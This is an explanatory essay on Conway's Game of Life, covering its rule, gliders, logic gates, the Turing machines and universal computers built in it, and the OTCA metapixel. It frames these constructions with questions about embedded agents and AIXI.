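# What the Turing universality of the Game of Life settles about embedded agents

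## What are the Game of Life, a universal computer and an embedded agent?

Conway's Game of Life, or Life for short, is a cellular automaton, an endless grid of square cells that are each either live or dead and all change at the same time by one fixed rule. According to *Conway's Game of Life* in LifeWiki, the enthusiasts' encyclopedia, the British mathematician John Horton Conway devised it while trying to simplify a self-copying machine that John von Neumann had designed on a far more complicated grid. Martin Gardner introduced it to the public in *Scientific American* in October 1970. Enthusiasts have since built working computers out of its cells, including Paul Rendell's Turing machines, so Life can carry out any computation that a program can describe.

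An agent is a system that takes in information and acts on it to pursue a goal. If an agent decides what to do by computing, and Life can compute anything computable, then it seems that Life can contain agents too. The strength of this argument depends on what a universal computer does and on how an agent inside a world differs from one outside it.

### The rule and the objects it produces

Every cell has eight neighbours, the four beside it and the four at its corners. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and any other live cell dies. All the cells change at the same moment, and each such change is a generation. In a column reprinted in *Wheels, Life, and Other Mathematical Amusements*, Gardner passed on Conway's advice to play with counters of two colours, because a newborn cell must not count as a neighbour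 until the next generation. Someone chooses which cells are live in generation 0, and the rule determines every later generation.

Conway chose the rule after long experimentation. He wanted no starting pattern that could easily be proved to grow without limit, some patterns that seemed to grow forever, and some simple patterns that changed for a long time before they died out, became static or settled into a cycle.

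The glider shows the rule at work. Its five live cells, in the position that the textbook *Conway's Game of Life* uses, pass through four generations like this (O is live, a dot is dead, and the window on the grid stays put):

```
gen 0    gen 1    gen 2    gen 3    gen 4
.O..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..O.     O.O.     ..O.     .O..     ..O.
OOO.     .OO.     O.O.     ..OO     ...O
....     .O..     .OO.     .OO.     .OOO
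```

In generation 0 the top cell and the cell at the left end of the row of three each have one live neighbour, so both die. The other three live cells have two or three live neighbours each and survive. Two dead cells have exactly three live neighbours, the one at the left end of the second row and the one below the middle of the row of three, and both come alive. The next step also has two deaths and two births, but one of the deaths is from crowding, because the second cell in the third row has four live neighbours. Generation 2 is generation 0 flipped about a diagonal and moved one row down. Two more steps, each with two deaths and two births, restore the original shape one cell lower and one cell further right. The pattern has moved, although no individual cell has, and it will keep moving until it runs into something.

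According to LifeWiki's *Glider*, Richard Guy spotted the first glider in 1969, when he saw a piece moving at generation 69 of a pattern that Conway's group was following by hand. Gliders became the usual way to send signals in Life machines because they can travel any distance.

A cell can affect only its neighbours in one generation, so no influence crosses the grid faster than one cell per generation. Conway named this limit the speed of light, and Life players write it *c*. The state of a cell after *t* generations therefore depends only on a square of the starting grid, centred on that cell and 2*t* + 1 cells on a side. The glider takes four generations to move one diagonal step, so its speed is *c*/4. Conway proved that nothing can travel diagonally faster than that.

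Several other kinds of object come up often. A still life, such as the two-by-two block, never changes. An oscillator repeats itself. For example, the blinker, a row of three cells, turns from horizontal to vertical and back every two generations. A gun is a stationary pattern that emits gliders or other moving objects forever. The first gun, found by a team under Bill Gosper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, releases a glider every 30 generations. In November 1970 it won the team the $50 prize that Conway had offered for settling whether a finite pattern can grow without limit. An eater is a stable object that destroys certain objects that hit it and then recovers its shape. Ash is the scattered still lifes and oscillators that remain after an irregular region settles down.

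A small change to the starting pattern can greatly change what follows. The R-pentomino has five cells, as many as the glider, and takes 1,103 generations to settle. It leaves 19 small objects that stay in place and six gliders that travel away. A seven-cell letter H vanishes on the sixth generation, but moving its centre cell up by one produces a pattern that takes 173 generations to settle.

### Turing machines and universality

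Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, wanted an exact account of what a person can calculate by following rules, and he compared such a person to a simple machine. The machine scans a tape one square at a time, and each square is blank or holds one symbol. The machine is in one of a finite number of states. For each pair of state and scanned symbol, a table lists what symbol to write, which way to step and what state to enter next. For example, a table with two lines can print 010101 endlessly. In state 1, on a blank square, the machine writes 0, steps right and enters state 2. In state 2, on a blank square, it writes 1, steps right and enters state 1.

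A Turing machine is useful only if people agree on a code for its input and output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine that adds 3 and 4. The number *n* is written as *n* + 1 ones, so the machine starts at the left end of four ones, a zero and five ones. It erases the first one, turns the zero into a one, erases one more from the left and halts on a block of eight ones, which stands for 7. Somebody has to write the tape beforehand and read the block afterwards. Any claim that a physical system has computed something involves an encoder, which turns the input into a starting state, and a decoder, which reads the result back out.

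The definition allows the machine unlimited tape and time, so a function can count as computable even if computing it would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. The definition also covers only machines that have all their data before they start, a restriction that matters for agents. Turing described a choice machine, which halts at certain points until an outside operator makes a choice for it, but he then dealt only with automatic machines, whose every step follows from the table and the tape.

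A machine with a table for adding can only add, but Turing discovered that one machine with a fixed table can do the work of all the others. To make this universal machine imitate another, someone writes the other machine's table, in a code made up of a few letters, at the beginning of the universal machine's tape. Further along the tape, the universal machine keeps a record of the other machine's symbols, its state and the square it is scanning. In each round, the universal machine compares the latest record with the coded table, symbol by symbol, until it finds the line that applies. It then marks the instructions in that line and copies out a new record with the change made. The procedure consists of finding, comparing, copying and erasing symbols, and a different program requires only a different tape.

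Most computer scientists accept the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can solve any problem that a step-by-step procedure can solve. The thesis concerns which functions a system can compute and leaves open how it computes them. A system that can compute every computable function is Turing-complete, or universal. Such a system needs unlimited memory, which Life's endless grid supplies. *Turing completeness*, a page on bbchallenge's wiki about small Turing machines, includes the memory requirement in its definition and lists Life as an example. *Think Complexity*, a textbook from Green Tea Press, also describes Life as Turing-complete, with the proviso "at least in theory". A universal computer in Life is therefore a pattern that can carry out any Turing machine's computation, given enough space and time.

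In Turing's paper, a machine's table is separate from its tape, and no symbol on the tape can damage the table. When a Turing machine is built in Life, its table, scanning head and tape all consist of cells that follow the same rule as every other cell on the grid.

### Agents outside and inside their world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to show what this kind of change means for an agent. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only on the screen and acts on only through the controller, so for him the game amounts to a function from button presses to pictures. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Nothing in the game can reach him, and he never has to think about himself.

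Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, puts Alexei's position into a formula. With *m* as the last step, the action at step *k* is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The letters *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards. *U* is a universal Turing machine, and *q* is a program for it that might be the environment. Given the agent's actions as input, *q* outputs observations and rewards. The last sum includes only programs whose output matches the given sequence of observations and rewards. It gives each program the weight 2^−ℓ(*q*), where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length, so shorter programs get more weight. The other sums run over all the observations and rewards the environment might send back, and each maximum picks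 the best action at that turn. The environment affects the agent only through the *o*'s and *r*'s, and no value of either can slow AIXI down, erase its memory or switch it off.

Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic. They add that AIXI, which under some assumptions does reasonably well in every computable environment, is not itself computable, so no universal computer could run it as defined. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) argues that an environment containing a second AIXI therefore falls outside the class of environments the first one considers, and that any guarantee based on that class no longer applies.

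Emmy, the other character, is part of the world she is trying to change. Her actions are facts about that world, so she has no function to feed them into. If she knows that she will not take action A, then P(A) is zero, and the usual formula for how likely outcome B would be if she did, P(A and B)/P(A), gives 0/0. She is also smaller than her world, so she cannot hold an exact model of it. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of an embedded agent: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and its parts are similar to those of the environment. They warn that these features are closely connected. For instance, an agent can modify itself because it has parts.

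Any finite pattern in Life has three of these marks. Its edge is a line that an observer draws, and the rule applies in the same way on both sides of it. The pattern takes up a finite patch of an endless grid, and it consists of the same cells as everything else there. Even a block has all three marks, so they are not enough to make a pattern an agent. But any agent that Life might hold would also be made of the same stuff as its world, smaller than that world, and open to being changed by it.

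### One inference, three claims

The conclusion that Life contains agents combines three claims that need separate evidence. The argument for it from universality is that Life can run any program and that an agent's decision procedure, which turns the agent's observations into its next action, is a program.

One is that the program can run. This requires an encoder, a decoder and a starting state of the whole grid from which the cells go through the program's steps. The designer may set every cell, including the empty ones around the pattern, and may write the agent's observations into the pattern in advance, as somebody wrote 3 and 4 on the adding machine's tape.

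Whether the machine running the program persists is a separate question, in which the designer chooses only the machine's own cells. The rest are uncontrolled surroundings, cells whose starting states the designer neither chose nor knew, and they may hold ash or send gliders. One grid on which everything works is enough to show that a program can run, but showing that the machine persists requires a single pattern that keeps working in all, or at least most, of the grids that might surround it.

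A further claim is that the machine can perceive and affect what lies outside it. For this, cells inside the machine must come to depend on cells outside it in a way the program can use, and the program's output must change outside cells in a way that serves its goal. The task may be small, such as detecting a nearby block and removing it, or enormous, such as starting in one corner of a randomly filled grid and determining what the whole grid looks like much later.

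For Alexei, surviving, computing and interacting with the environment always go together, because the set-up gives him a screen and a controller and keeps him out of harm's way. In Life, a pattern can do some of these without the others. A block alone on an empty grid lasts forever but computes nothing. A gun sends out gliders endlessly but takes in no information about where they go. A computer with nothing around it can finish its program without meeting another object.

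## How is a universal computer built in Life, and what has been proved?

To run programs, a pattern in Life needs signals that carry bits, gates that combine them and a memory that can grow without limit. Conway described how gliders and blocks could supply all three in *Winning Ways for Your Mathematical Plays* (1982), written with Elwyn Berlekamp and Richard Guy. Enthusiasts have since built complete computers that anyone can load into Golly, a free program for running cellular automata.

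### Gates made from gliders

A Gosper gun emits a glider every 30 generations. If its stream is divided into slots of that length, with a glider standing for 1 and an empty slot for 0, it carries one bit per slot, much like a wire. Rendell's *Turing Machine Universality of the Game of Life* (2014) lists the gates that Conway made from such streams. They all depend on two gliders destroying each other and leaving nothing behind when they meet at right angles with the right timing.

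In a NOT gate, a gun fires an unbroken stream of gliders across the path of the input. Each glider in the input destroys one of the gun's gliders, and each gap lets one through, so the gun's stream leaves the crossing with a glider wherever the input had none.

An AND gate uses the same collision twice. Call the two inputs A and B, and call the gun's stream the sampler. The sampler crosses A and then B, and the output is whatever is left of B. For a single slot there are four cases:

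| A | B | Sampler after it crosses A | What is left of B (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | glider | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | glider | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | no glider | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | no glider | 1 |

If A is 1, its glider removes the sampler's glider, so B's glider, if there is one, passes through. If A is 0, the sampler's glider survives and destroys any glider from B. If B has no glider either, the sampler's glider keeps going, and the designer has to place an eater in its path to keep it from hitting something further away.

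An OR gate uses what is left of the sampler instead of B. The sampler's glider gets past both inputs only when both are 0, so inverting the result with a NOT gate gives 1 whenever A or B is 1. Enough NOT and AND gates can reproduce any table of inputs and outputs.

Routing the signals takes more ingenuity. Two full streams from Gosper guns cannot cross without collisions, but streams with one glider every 60 generations can. Conway thinned his streams with the kickback reaction, in which two gliders meet at right angles, one vanishes, and the other goes back the way it came. Builders also need reflectors. The buckaroo, for example, is an oscillator that throws off a spark, a few cells that would soon die by themselves but can turn a passing glider through a right angle. Copying a signal needs another device, because using a glider usually destroys it. In Conway's duplicator, only every tenth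 glider in a stream carries information, and the other places in the stream are used to make the copies.

David Buckingham and Mark Niemiec built an adder from parts like these in the mid-1980s. It takes in two binary numbers as streams, lowest digit first, with one digit every 60 generations. Given 0111 (14) and 1100 (3), it outputs 10001 (17) in 900 generations. Each carry travels round a loop inside the adder and returns 60 generations later, in time for the next pair of digits. A loop can also serve as memory, since gliders can circulate forever on a closed track of reflectors.

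### A number stored as a distance

A circuit with a fixed number of loops can hold only a fixed number of bits, but a Turing machine may need any amount of tape, so gates alone do not make Life universal. Conway solved this with a counter machine, also called a register machine, which replaces the tape with a few counters that can each hold a whole number of any size. Apart from halting, the machine can only add 1 to a counter or subtract 1 from it, and if the counter is already zero, it jumps to a different instruction instead of subtracting. To add X to Y, for instance, it subtracts 1 from X, adds 1 to Y, and repeats until X is zero.

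Marvin Minsky had shown in 1967 that such a machine can do whatever a Turing machine can. His method represents the two halves of the tape as binary numbers, with the lowest digit next to the head. Suppose the tape holds 11 to the left of the head, 0 under it and 101 to the right, so the left number is 3 and the right number is 5. If the Turing machine writes 1 and moves right, the left number doubles and gains the new symbol, which makes 7. The right number halves to 2, and the remainder, 1, is the symbol now under the head. Doubling and halving take only a short program of additions and subtractions.

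Conway stored each number as the distance between a block and a base position. Salvos of gliders push the block away along a diagonal or pull it back. According to Life Lexicon's *Sliding block memory*, Conway used two gliders to pull the block in by three diagonal spaces and thirty to push it out by the same amount. Dean Hickerson later found a way to pull it in by one space with two gliders and push it out by one space with three. His working version, from 1990, fires a salvo every 120 generations. During each subtraction, it also sends an extra glider across the pattern. The reaction deletes this glider when the count reaches zero, which lets the rest of the machine detect zero. Because the block can move any distance across the empty plane, the pattern can hold a number of any size without new parts.

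When a tape is stored this way, *n* binary digits on one side of the head can make a number as large as 2^*n* − 1, and the block must stand that many steps from its base. Fifty digits can require more than 10^15 steps. To halve or double the number, the machine has to count through it one unit at a time, so the running time also grows exponentially. Rendell built a counter machine with 11 counters and 83 instructions that simulates Turing machines. It took 194 million generations to change the tape 0100010 into 0111110.

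### From a design to complete machines

Accounts differ on how much Conway proved. LifeWiki's *Universal computer* credits him with a proof in 1982. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist Stephen Wolfram wrote that Conway had worked on an explicit proof using register machines but had apparently never completed it. Wolfram accepted that Life is universal, and he printed pictures of a working NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1 and is enough by itself to build any logic circuit. But he complained that people often treated the existence of gates as a proof of universality. The Turing machines built in Life by then had tapes of fixed length, and he warned that anyone extending such a construction could easily miss a rare mismatch in position or timing.

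The disagreement is largely about how much detail a proof needs. Conway had described parts that would suffice, but by early 2002 nobody had assembled them into a complete machine with unlimited memory.

Paul Chapman built a universal computer in Life in November 2002. His pattern is a universal counter machine, which can imitate any other counter machine from a description held in its own counters. Twelve counters, adapted from Hickerson's, stand in a line along the top, and each of the 87 instructions has its own row below. An instruction starts when a spaceship, a pattern that moves horizontally or vertically, travels along its row. The spaceship splits in two. One copy goes to a counter and changes it, and the other goes back to prepare the next instruction. A subtraction prepares two possible next instructions, and the signal that comes back from the counter starts one and cancels the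 other.

Chapman encoded the description of the simulated machine in five numbers by using the entries of each list as exponents of successive primes. Two counters that each hold 1 become 2¹ × 3¹ = 6, and the machine recovers an entry by counting how many times the number divides evenly by the corresponding prime. The pattern starts with 240,000 live cells in an area of 3,800 by 18,860 cells. It takes 1,560 instruction cycles and 32.5 million generations to compute 1 + 1. According to Rendell, the running time becomes excessive once the simulated program has more than three or four instructions.

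A second version by Chapman, built from still lifes that return to their original shape after a glider sets them off, shows that Wolfram was right to worry about timing. The signal that starts an instruction continues down a column past the other instructions, and it moves more slowly than the gliders that prepare them. A glider can therefore overtake the signal and prepare an instruction further down, which the signal then starts as well. Two instructions are now running, and the number soon grows exponentially. The programmer can prevent this in Chapman's program by adding an instruction that only leads on to the distant one. The added instruction sits closer to the one being carried out, so the signal has already passed it when the glider arrives to prepare it. With this addition, the machine adds 1 and 1 in 75 million generations.

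Adam P. Goucher developed Chapman's still-life design into a larger machine in 2009. It starts with 482,000 live cells in an area of 84,600 by 73,400, and it uses only five kinds of still life, chosen because gliders can build them easily. Besides sliding-block counters, it has three unlimited binary tapes, for its program, its data and its markers. According to *Universal computer*, the tapes let it store data in space proportional to the data's length, whereas a register machine needs exponential space. Goucher's machine also has an arm for building other patterns.

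### Rendell's Turing machine

Paul Rendell had meanwhile built a Turing machine directly, so that an observer can read the symbols off its tape. He completed the first version in April 2000. It has three states and three symbols, and its program doubles a row of 1s:

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 | Reads 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | write 0, go left, enter state 2 | write 2, go left, enter state 1 | write 2, go right, stay in state 0 |
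| 1 | write 2, go right, enter state 0 | unused | write 2, go left, stay in state 1 |
| 2 | halt | unused | write 1, go left, stay in state 2 |

The machine starts on the leftmost 1. In state 0 it turns a 1 into a 2, and in state 1 it moves left to the first blank and writes another 2 there. It goes back and forth like this until no 1s are left. Then, in state 2, it moves left and turns every 2 into a 1, so a tape that began with 11 ends with 1111.

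The pattern stores the same table in a three-by-three grid of memory cells. In each memory cell, up to eight gliders circulate in a loop that takes 240 generations. One of the eight places in the loop gives the direction of movement, three give the symbol to write and four give the next state. Three bits allow eight symbols and four bits allow 16 states, so the same design can hold a larger table.

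At the start of a machine cycle, one group of signals carries the current state and another carries the symbol on the tape. Each row in the grid of memory cells has a state's number stored beside it, and each column has a symbol's number. A circuit at the end of each row or column compares the incoming number with the stored one, bit by bit, and any difference knocks a glider out of a test stream. Only the matching row and the matching column send out a spaceship each. The two spaceships collide and leave a block next to the memory cell where the row and column meet. A spark from a nearby oscillator turns the block into a glider, which opens a gap in the stream of gliders that normally blocks the memory cell's exit.

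The gap is just long enough for a copy of the eight bits to escape while the original keeps circulating. Eight spaceships fly past in a row and pick up the data. Each escaping glider destroys one spaceship, and a missing spaceship stands for 1. The address signals enter at one corner of the grid and the data leave at the opposite corner, so the trip takes the same time for every memory cell.

The hardest problem was keeping these signals synchronized. Rendell solved it with a pattern he calls the fanout, which copies a glider signal. The fanout works in eight arrangements, and the timing of one copy relative to the other shifts by one generation from each arrangement to the next, so one of the eight will fit when a builder has to close a loop of an exact length.

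### Two stacks that form a tape

The data from the grid then split. The next state travels around a delay loop back to the grid for the next cycle, and the new symbol goes to the tape.

The tape consists of two stacks, one for the symbols to the left of the head and one for those to the right. In a stack, the last item put in is the first to come out. To move the head right, the machine pushes the new symbol onto the left stack and pops the next symbol off the right stack. All the other symbols shift by one place, so in effect the tape slides past a stationary head. The machine starts its next cycle while this shift is still travelling outward from one stack cell to the next.

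Each stack cell holds its symbol as gliders bouncing between two walls, and each wall is a stream of gliders. When a trapped glider meets a wall, the kickback reaction sends it back and uses up one glider from the stream. According to Rendell's *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life*, the number of generations in a round trip must be a multiple of both 30, the spacing of the gliders in the wall, and four, the glider's period. The walls must also be a whole number of cells apart. The shortest possible round trip is 120 generations, with walls 15 cells apart, because 60, the only smaller common multiple, would put the walls seven and a half cells apart. The machine releases a symbol by leaving gaps in the wall at the right moments.

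This first machine has 36,500 live cells in an area of 1,700 by 1,600 cells and takes 11,040 generations for each machine cycle. Doubling 11 takes 15 full cycles, or 165,600 generations. The machine halts when it reads a table entry that contains no gliders. The circuit that drives the stacks then stays idle because nothing triggers it, and the answer remains trapped in the stack cells.

### Making the machine universal and its tape endless

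In 2010 Rendell enlarged the grid to hold a universal machine with 13 states and eight symbols. Its tape holds a copy of the imitated machine's tape and a list of that machine's instructions. A typical entry in the list is 100C00. The 1 is the symbol to write, and the 0 after it means "move left". The rest gives the position of the next instruction, which is one place to the left in the list if the imitated machine now reads 0 and two places to the left if it reads 1. The universal machine's head travels from the list to the copied tape and back once for each step it imitates.

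This pattern covers 12,690 by 12,652 cells and takes 18,960 generations per cycle. Imitating the string doubler on a row of three symbols took 6,113 cycles, or about 116 million generations. Rendell ran it on a laptop in under two minutes using HashLife, an algorithm that stores how regions of the grid develop and reuses the results when the same regions recur.

The tape was still finite, with 72 cells in each stack. An endless row of empty stack cells in both directions would remove this limit, but it would make the starting pattern infinite. Computer scientists call a Turing machine weakly universal if it needs a tape prepared with an endlessly repeating pattern. The distinction matters because the preparation could contain part of the answer. Rendell notes that preparing a blank medium can take a lot of information, and that somebody has to show that none of it concerns the calculation.

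In 2011 Rendell removed the need for an infinite pattern by making the machine build its own tape. A convoy of rakes, which are moving patterns that release gliders at regular intervals, flies on either side of each stack. Gliders from the two convoys collide beyond the end of the stack and construct a new stack cell. They first lay down a field of still lifes, and further gliders then turn some of these into the cell's oscillating parts. Finally, two gliders remove the eaters that sealed off the new cell from the rest of the stack, making the stack one cell longer. Rendell worked backwards from the finished cell to empty space to find an order of construction in which no part got in the way of another.

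The rakes extend the tape much faster than the machine can use it. A constructor adds about 2,700 stack cells in a million generations. The redesigned machine takes 23,040 generations per cycle, so it completes only 43 cycles in that time, and its head can move at most one place along the tape in each cycle. The complete pattern starts with 692,000 live cells in a square about 100,000 cells wide. It takes 141 million generations to double the row of three symbols, and by then it has 971 million live cells and is still extending its tape, although the calculation is over.

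A Turing machine uses only a finite part of its tape in any finite time, so a growing tape is enough if each new piece exists by the time the head reaches it. This answers the objection in Hubert (2020), *Turing Completeness, Logic Gates, and the Universality of Conway's Game of Life*, that Turing machines in Life are never complete because nobody can model an infinite tape.

### Computers with ordinary processors

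Later builders have aimed at machines that are easier to program. Nicolas Loizeau's 2016 computer has 1,571,767 live cells in an area of 311,607 by 303,995, according to LifeWiki's *8-bit programmable computer*. Its 13 instructions include adding, copying, printing and jumping to another line. The machine's documentation, *Building a computer in Conway's game of life*, describes a processor assembled from four basic parts: a gun, a reflector, a duplicator and an eater. A program has up to 32 lines, and one example finds the greatest common divisor of 8 and 6 by Euclid's method. Each clock cycle takes 2,003,880 generations. The machine carries out an instruction in the first part of the cycle and adds 1 to the line number in the rest.

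Loizeau's computer has eight variables of eight bits each, one of which holds the line number. Because its memory is finite, it can be in only a finite number of states, so it is not a universal computer in the strict sense. Chapman's counters are much clumsier but do meet the definition, because a block can always move further out. In 2021 Loizeau published a scalable version that supports up to 128 variables of up to 32 bits each and has a display of 32 by 32 pixels.

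The most recent Life machine in *Universal computer* is the 323, which a forum member known as blah released in December 2024. It is a 32-bit processor with 15 registers and keeps its program and data in the same memory, as most ordinary computers do. Its builder designed it to run quickly under HashLife.

The table compares five of the machines. The figure for Chapman's is an average over the run that added 1 and 1.

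| Machine | Starting area in cells | Generations per cycle | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendell's first Turing machine, 2000 | 1,700 × 1,600 | 11,040 | short fixed tape |
| Chapman's counter machine, 2002 | 3,800 × 18,860 | about 20,800 | unlimited counters |
| Rendell's universal machine, 2010 | 12,690 × 12,652 | 18,960 | fixed tape |
| Rendell's machine with growing tape, 2011 | about 100,000 × 100,000 | 23,040 | unlimited tape |
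| Loizeau's 8-bit computer, 2016 | 311,607 × 303,995 | 2,003,880 | eight bytes |

Some people have also built computers out of metapixels, large Life patterns that each act as one cell of a simulated automaton.

### The exact theorem

Running one of these machines confirms that it works for one program and one input. Showing that it works for all programs requires an argument, which can be based on the regular structure of Rendell's machine. Its table is finite, so a builder can check every entry. Each stack cell is a shifted copy of its neighbour and receives the same signals after the same delay, so a symbol that passes correctly between one pair of neighbouring cells will pass correctly between any other. The rakes build every new stack cell with the same sequence of gliders. Each machine cycle lasts a whole multiple of 240 generations, the length of the memory loops, so signals stay in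 step throughout the run.

The argument assumes that nothing else is on the grid. Hubert defines a finite pattern as an arrangement of cells inside a box with every cell outside the box dead, and all these machines run in this setting. They also depend on the empty space around them to dispose of their waste. Rendell's universal machine discards the gliders it has used to look up its table, and they travel away across the plane in a long double line. In the version with a fixed tape, the whole pattern was about 35 million cells across by the end of the string doubler's run, which is as far as a glider can travel in that time.

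The theorem also requires that the encoder always finish, even for programs that run forever. Without this restriction, the encoder could work out the answer in advance and write it into the pattern, and a few blocks that never change would count as a computer. For Rendell's universal machine, the encoder changes only the gliders that load the tape, since the table, stacks and rakes are the same for every program.

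For every program and every input, a fixed encoder can write down a finite starting pattern that runs the program on that input, provided that every other cell of the grid is dead in generation 0 and that nothing except the rule of Life ever changes a cell. The pattern reaches a recognisable halting state after a finite number of generations if and only if the program halts, and a fixed decoder can then read the program's output from the cells.

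## How does Life simulate itself?

Rendell's and Chapman's machines each run one program on an otherwise empty grid. A builder can also cover the whole grid with metapixels (also called metacells or unit cells), large patterns that each act as one cell, so that together they run Life on a larger scale. Each metapixel has to store whether it is on or off, collect the states of its eight neighbours, apply Life's rule, and present the result in a form that its neighbours can read.

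### From Bell's unit cell to the OTCA metapixel

David Bell built the first unit cell in 1996, and LifeWiki's *David Bell* gives its period as 5,760 generations. Like Conway's gates, its circuits run on gliders 30 generations apart. The circuits count the live neighbours and determine whether a particular glider should be present. That glider is the only difference between the on and off states, according to LifeWiki's *Unit cell*.

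Bell's unit cell was 500 cells wide. *David Bell's Unit Life Cell adjusted to 512^2* (2005) stretches it to 512, a power of two, which suits HashLife. The 12 extra cells delayed each glider by 48 generations. Because 48 is not a multiple of 30, much of the circuitry fell out of step and had to be retimed. A width of 515 would have added a delay of 60 generations and needed hardly any changes.

In 2004 Jared Prince modified Bell's design into the "deep cell", which lets one tiling simulate two separate grids at once. Brice Due then built the OTCA metapixel between the autumn of 2005 and the spring of 2006. Each metapixel is 2,048 by 2,048 cells, with a fringe of five cells that overlaps its neighbours, and takes 35,328 generations to simulate one. It is much bigger than Bell's cell, but an observer who zooms out can easily see whether it is on or off, and a builder can change the rule it follows.

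### One cycle of the OTCA metapixel

Ghassaei worked out the mechanism mostly by watching the pattern run in Golly. The pattern's clock consists of a block and a stream of spaceships. Each time the stream hits the block, it pulls the block eight cells towards the source and sends a glider off to the side. Eaters destroy most of these gliders, but gaps between the eaters let seven through at set points in the block's journey. When the block reaches the source, the clock destroys it and starts again with a new one. The stream repeats every 184 generations, and a full clock cycle takes 192 repeats.

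The first three gliders from the clock set off a gun that releases nine lightweight spaceships. These travel in single file clockwise around the edge of the metapixel and pass one memory unit for each neighbour. If the neighbour is off, the unit contains a beehive (a six-cell still life), and the ships fly past it. If the neighbour is on, the unit contains a block and a pond (an eight-cell still life). The ship at the front hits the pond and disappears, and the collision turns the unit back into a beehive. Each live neighbour therefore removes one ship, so five return when four neighbours are on and one returns when all eight are. Life Lexicon's *Honey bit* describes the same memory unit.

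The fourth glider from the clock launches a ship to meet the returning ships head-on. The front of their line has moved back one place for every ship lost, so the collision point depends on the number of live neighbours. Two gliders leave the collision in opposite directions, and each reaches the slot for that number of neighbours in one of two columns.

These columns contain the rule. One is for births and the other for survivals, and each has a slot for every number of live neighbors from 0 to 8. An eater in a slot means that the metapixel should be on next. For Life, the birth column has an eater in slot 3, and the survival column has eaters in slots 2 and 3. An eater destroys the arriving glider. In a slot without an eater, the glider turns a beehive into a block and a pond. The fifth and sixth gliders from the clock then send a ship past each column. A pond stops the ship, but otherwise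 the ship places a boat, a five-cell still life, in the logic circuit.

Let C be 1 if the metapixel is on. Let B and S be 1 if a ship got past the birth column and the survival column respectively. The seventh glider starts a circuit that computes

$$T = (C \wedge \neg S) \vee (\neg C \wedge B)$$

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The metapixel has to change its state when T is 1. With Life's three eaters in place, some of the cases are:

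| Current state | Live neighbours | Ships that return | B | S | T | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | off |
| on | 2 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | on |
| off | 2 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | off |
| off | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | on |
| on | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | off |

Another boat stores the state itself and is present only while the metapixel is off. If T is 1, a ship sets off a glider that removes this boat if it is present and creates it if it is missing. Two more ships go to opposite corners and switch the display. When the display is on, streams of spaceships from two sides fill the middle of the square and destroy each other where they meet.

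The metapixel then signals its state to its neighbours. Once per cycle, a ship flies towards the boat that stores the state. If the metapixel is off, the boat stops the ship. If it is on, the ship continues counterclockwise around the edge and triggers a glider at each of eight points. Each glider turns a neighbour's beehive into a block and a pond, ready for that neighbour's next count.

A builder changes the rule by adding or removing eaters. The metapixel has 18 slots for them, so it can follow any of the 2^18 = 262,144 rules in which a cell's next state depends only on its current state and its number of live neighbours. A later design, the p1 megacell (2008), can also follow rules in which it matters which neighbours are live. It consists almost entirely of still lifes, according to LifeWiki's *p1 megacell*.

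Each metapixel has its own columns, so metapixels with different rules can sit side by side. In 2017 a group of programmers used them to build a computer that plays Tetris. Hackaday reported that the game has all seven shapes and previews the next piece, and that the group also wrote an assembler and a compiler for the machine. The group designed the hardware in VarLife, an automaton with eight states, then replaced each VarLife cell with a metapixel. The project *lisp in life* later adapted the design to run a Lisp interpreter.

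### The cost of nesting

Ghassaei shows a 15 by 15 array of metapixels simulating Kok's galaxy, an oscillator that repeats every eight generations. Each simulated generation takes 35,328 generations of the real grid, so one repetition takes 282,624.

A simulated glider moves one metapixel diagonally in four simulated generations, so it takes 4 × 35,328 = 141,312 real generations to move 2,048 cells. That is a speed of *c*/69, compared with *c*/4 for a real glider. The simulated speed of light is one metapixel per simulated generation, or *c*/17.25. In Bell's smaller cell, a simulated glider moves at about *c*/46.

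Since the metapixel can follow Life's own rule, a builder can make a second level of metapixels out of metapixels. Each further level multiplies the width of a cell by 2,048 and the length of a generation by 35,328:

| Level | Width of one cell | Real generations per simulated generation | Speed of a glider |
|---|---|---|---|
| real grid | 1 | 1 | *c*/4 |
| first | 2,048 | 35,328 | *c*/69 |
| second | 4,194,304 | 1,248,067,584 | about *c*/1,190 |
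| third | about 8.6 billion | about 44 trillion | about *c*/20,500 |

In December 2016 Adam P. Goucher presented a blinker at the second level. According to the LifeWiki article *OTCA metapixel*, it repeats every 2,496,135,168 generations, and Golly can run the full period in about a day. HashLife's memory use and running time grow exponentially with the number of levels, which makes a third level impractical, according to the notes to the web animation *Life Universe*.

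The animation lets a viewer zoom in or out without end. Its author relied on the fact that the cells inside a metapixel in a complete tiling depend only on the current states of nine metapixels (itself and its eight neighbours), the metapixel's own previous state and the point it has reached in its cycle. That gives 2^9 × 2 × 35,328, or about 36 million, possible pictures. They would fill 138 tebibytes uncompressed, but they repeat each other so much that the author compressed them to about four mebibytes. The program keeps time as a number in base 35,328, with one digit for each level. When a viewer zooms out past the highest level calculated so far, the program picks a still larger metapixel that fits what is already on the screen.

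A slowdown by a fixed factor doesn't change what a simulated machine can compute, but it would matter for an agent made of metapixels that had to react to events on the real grid. During one simulated generation, a real glider can cross more than four metapixels.

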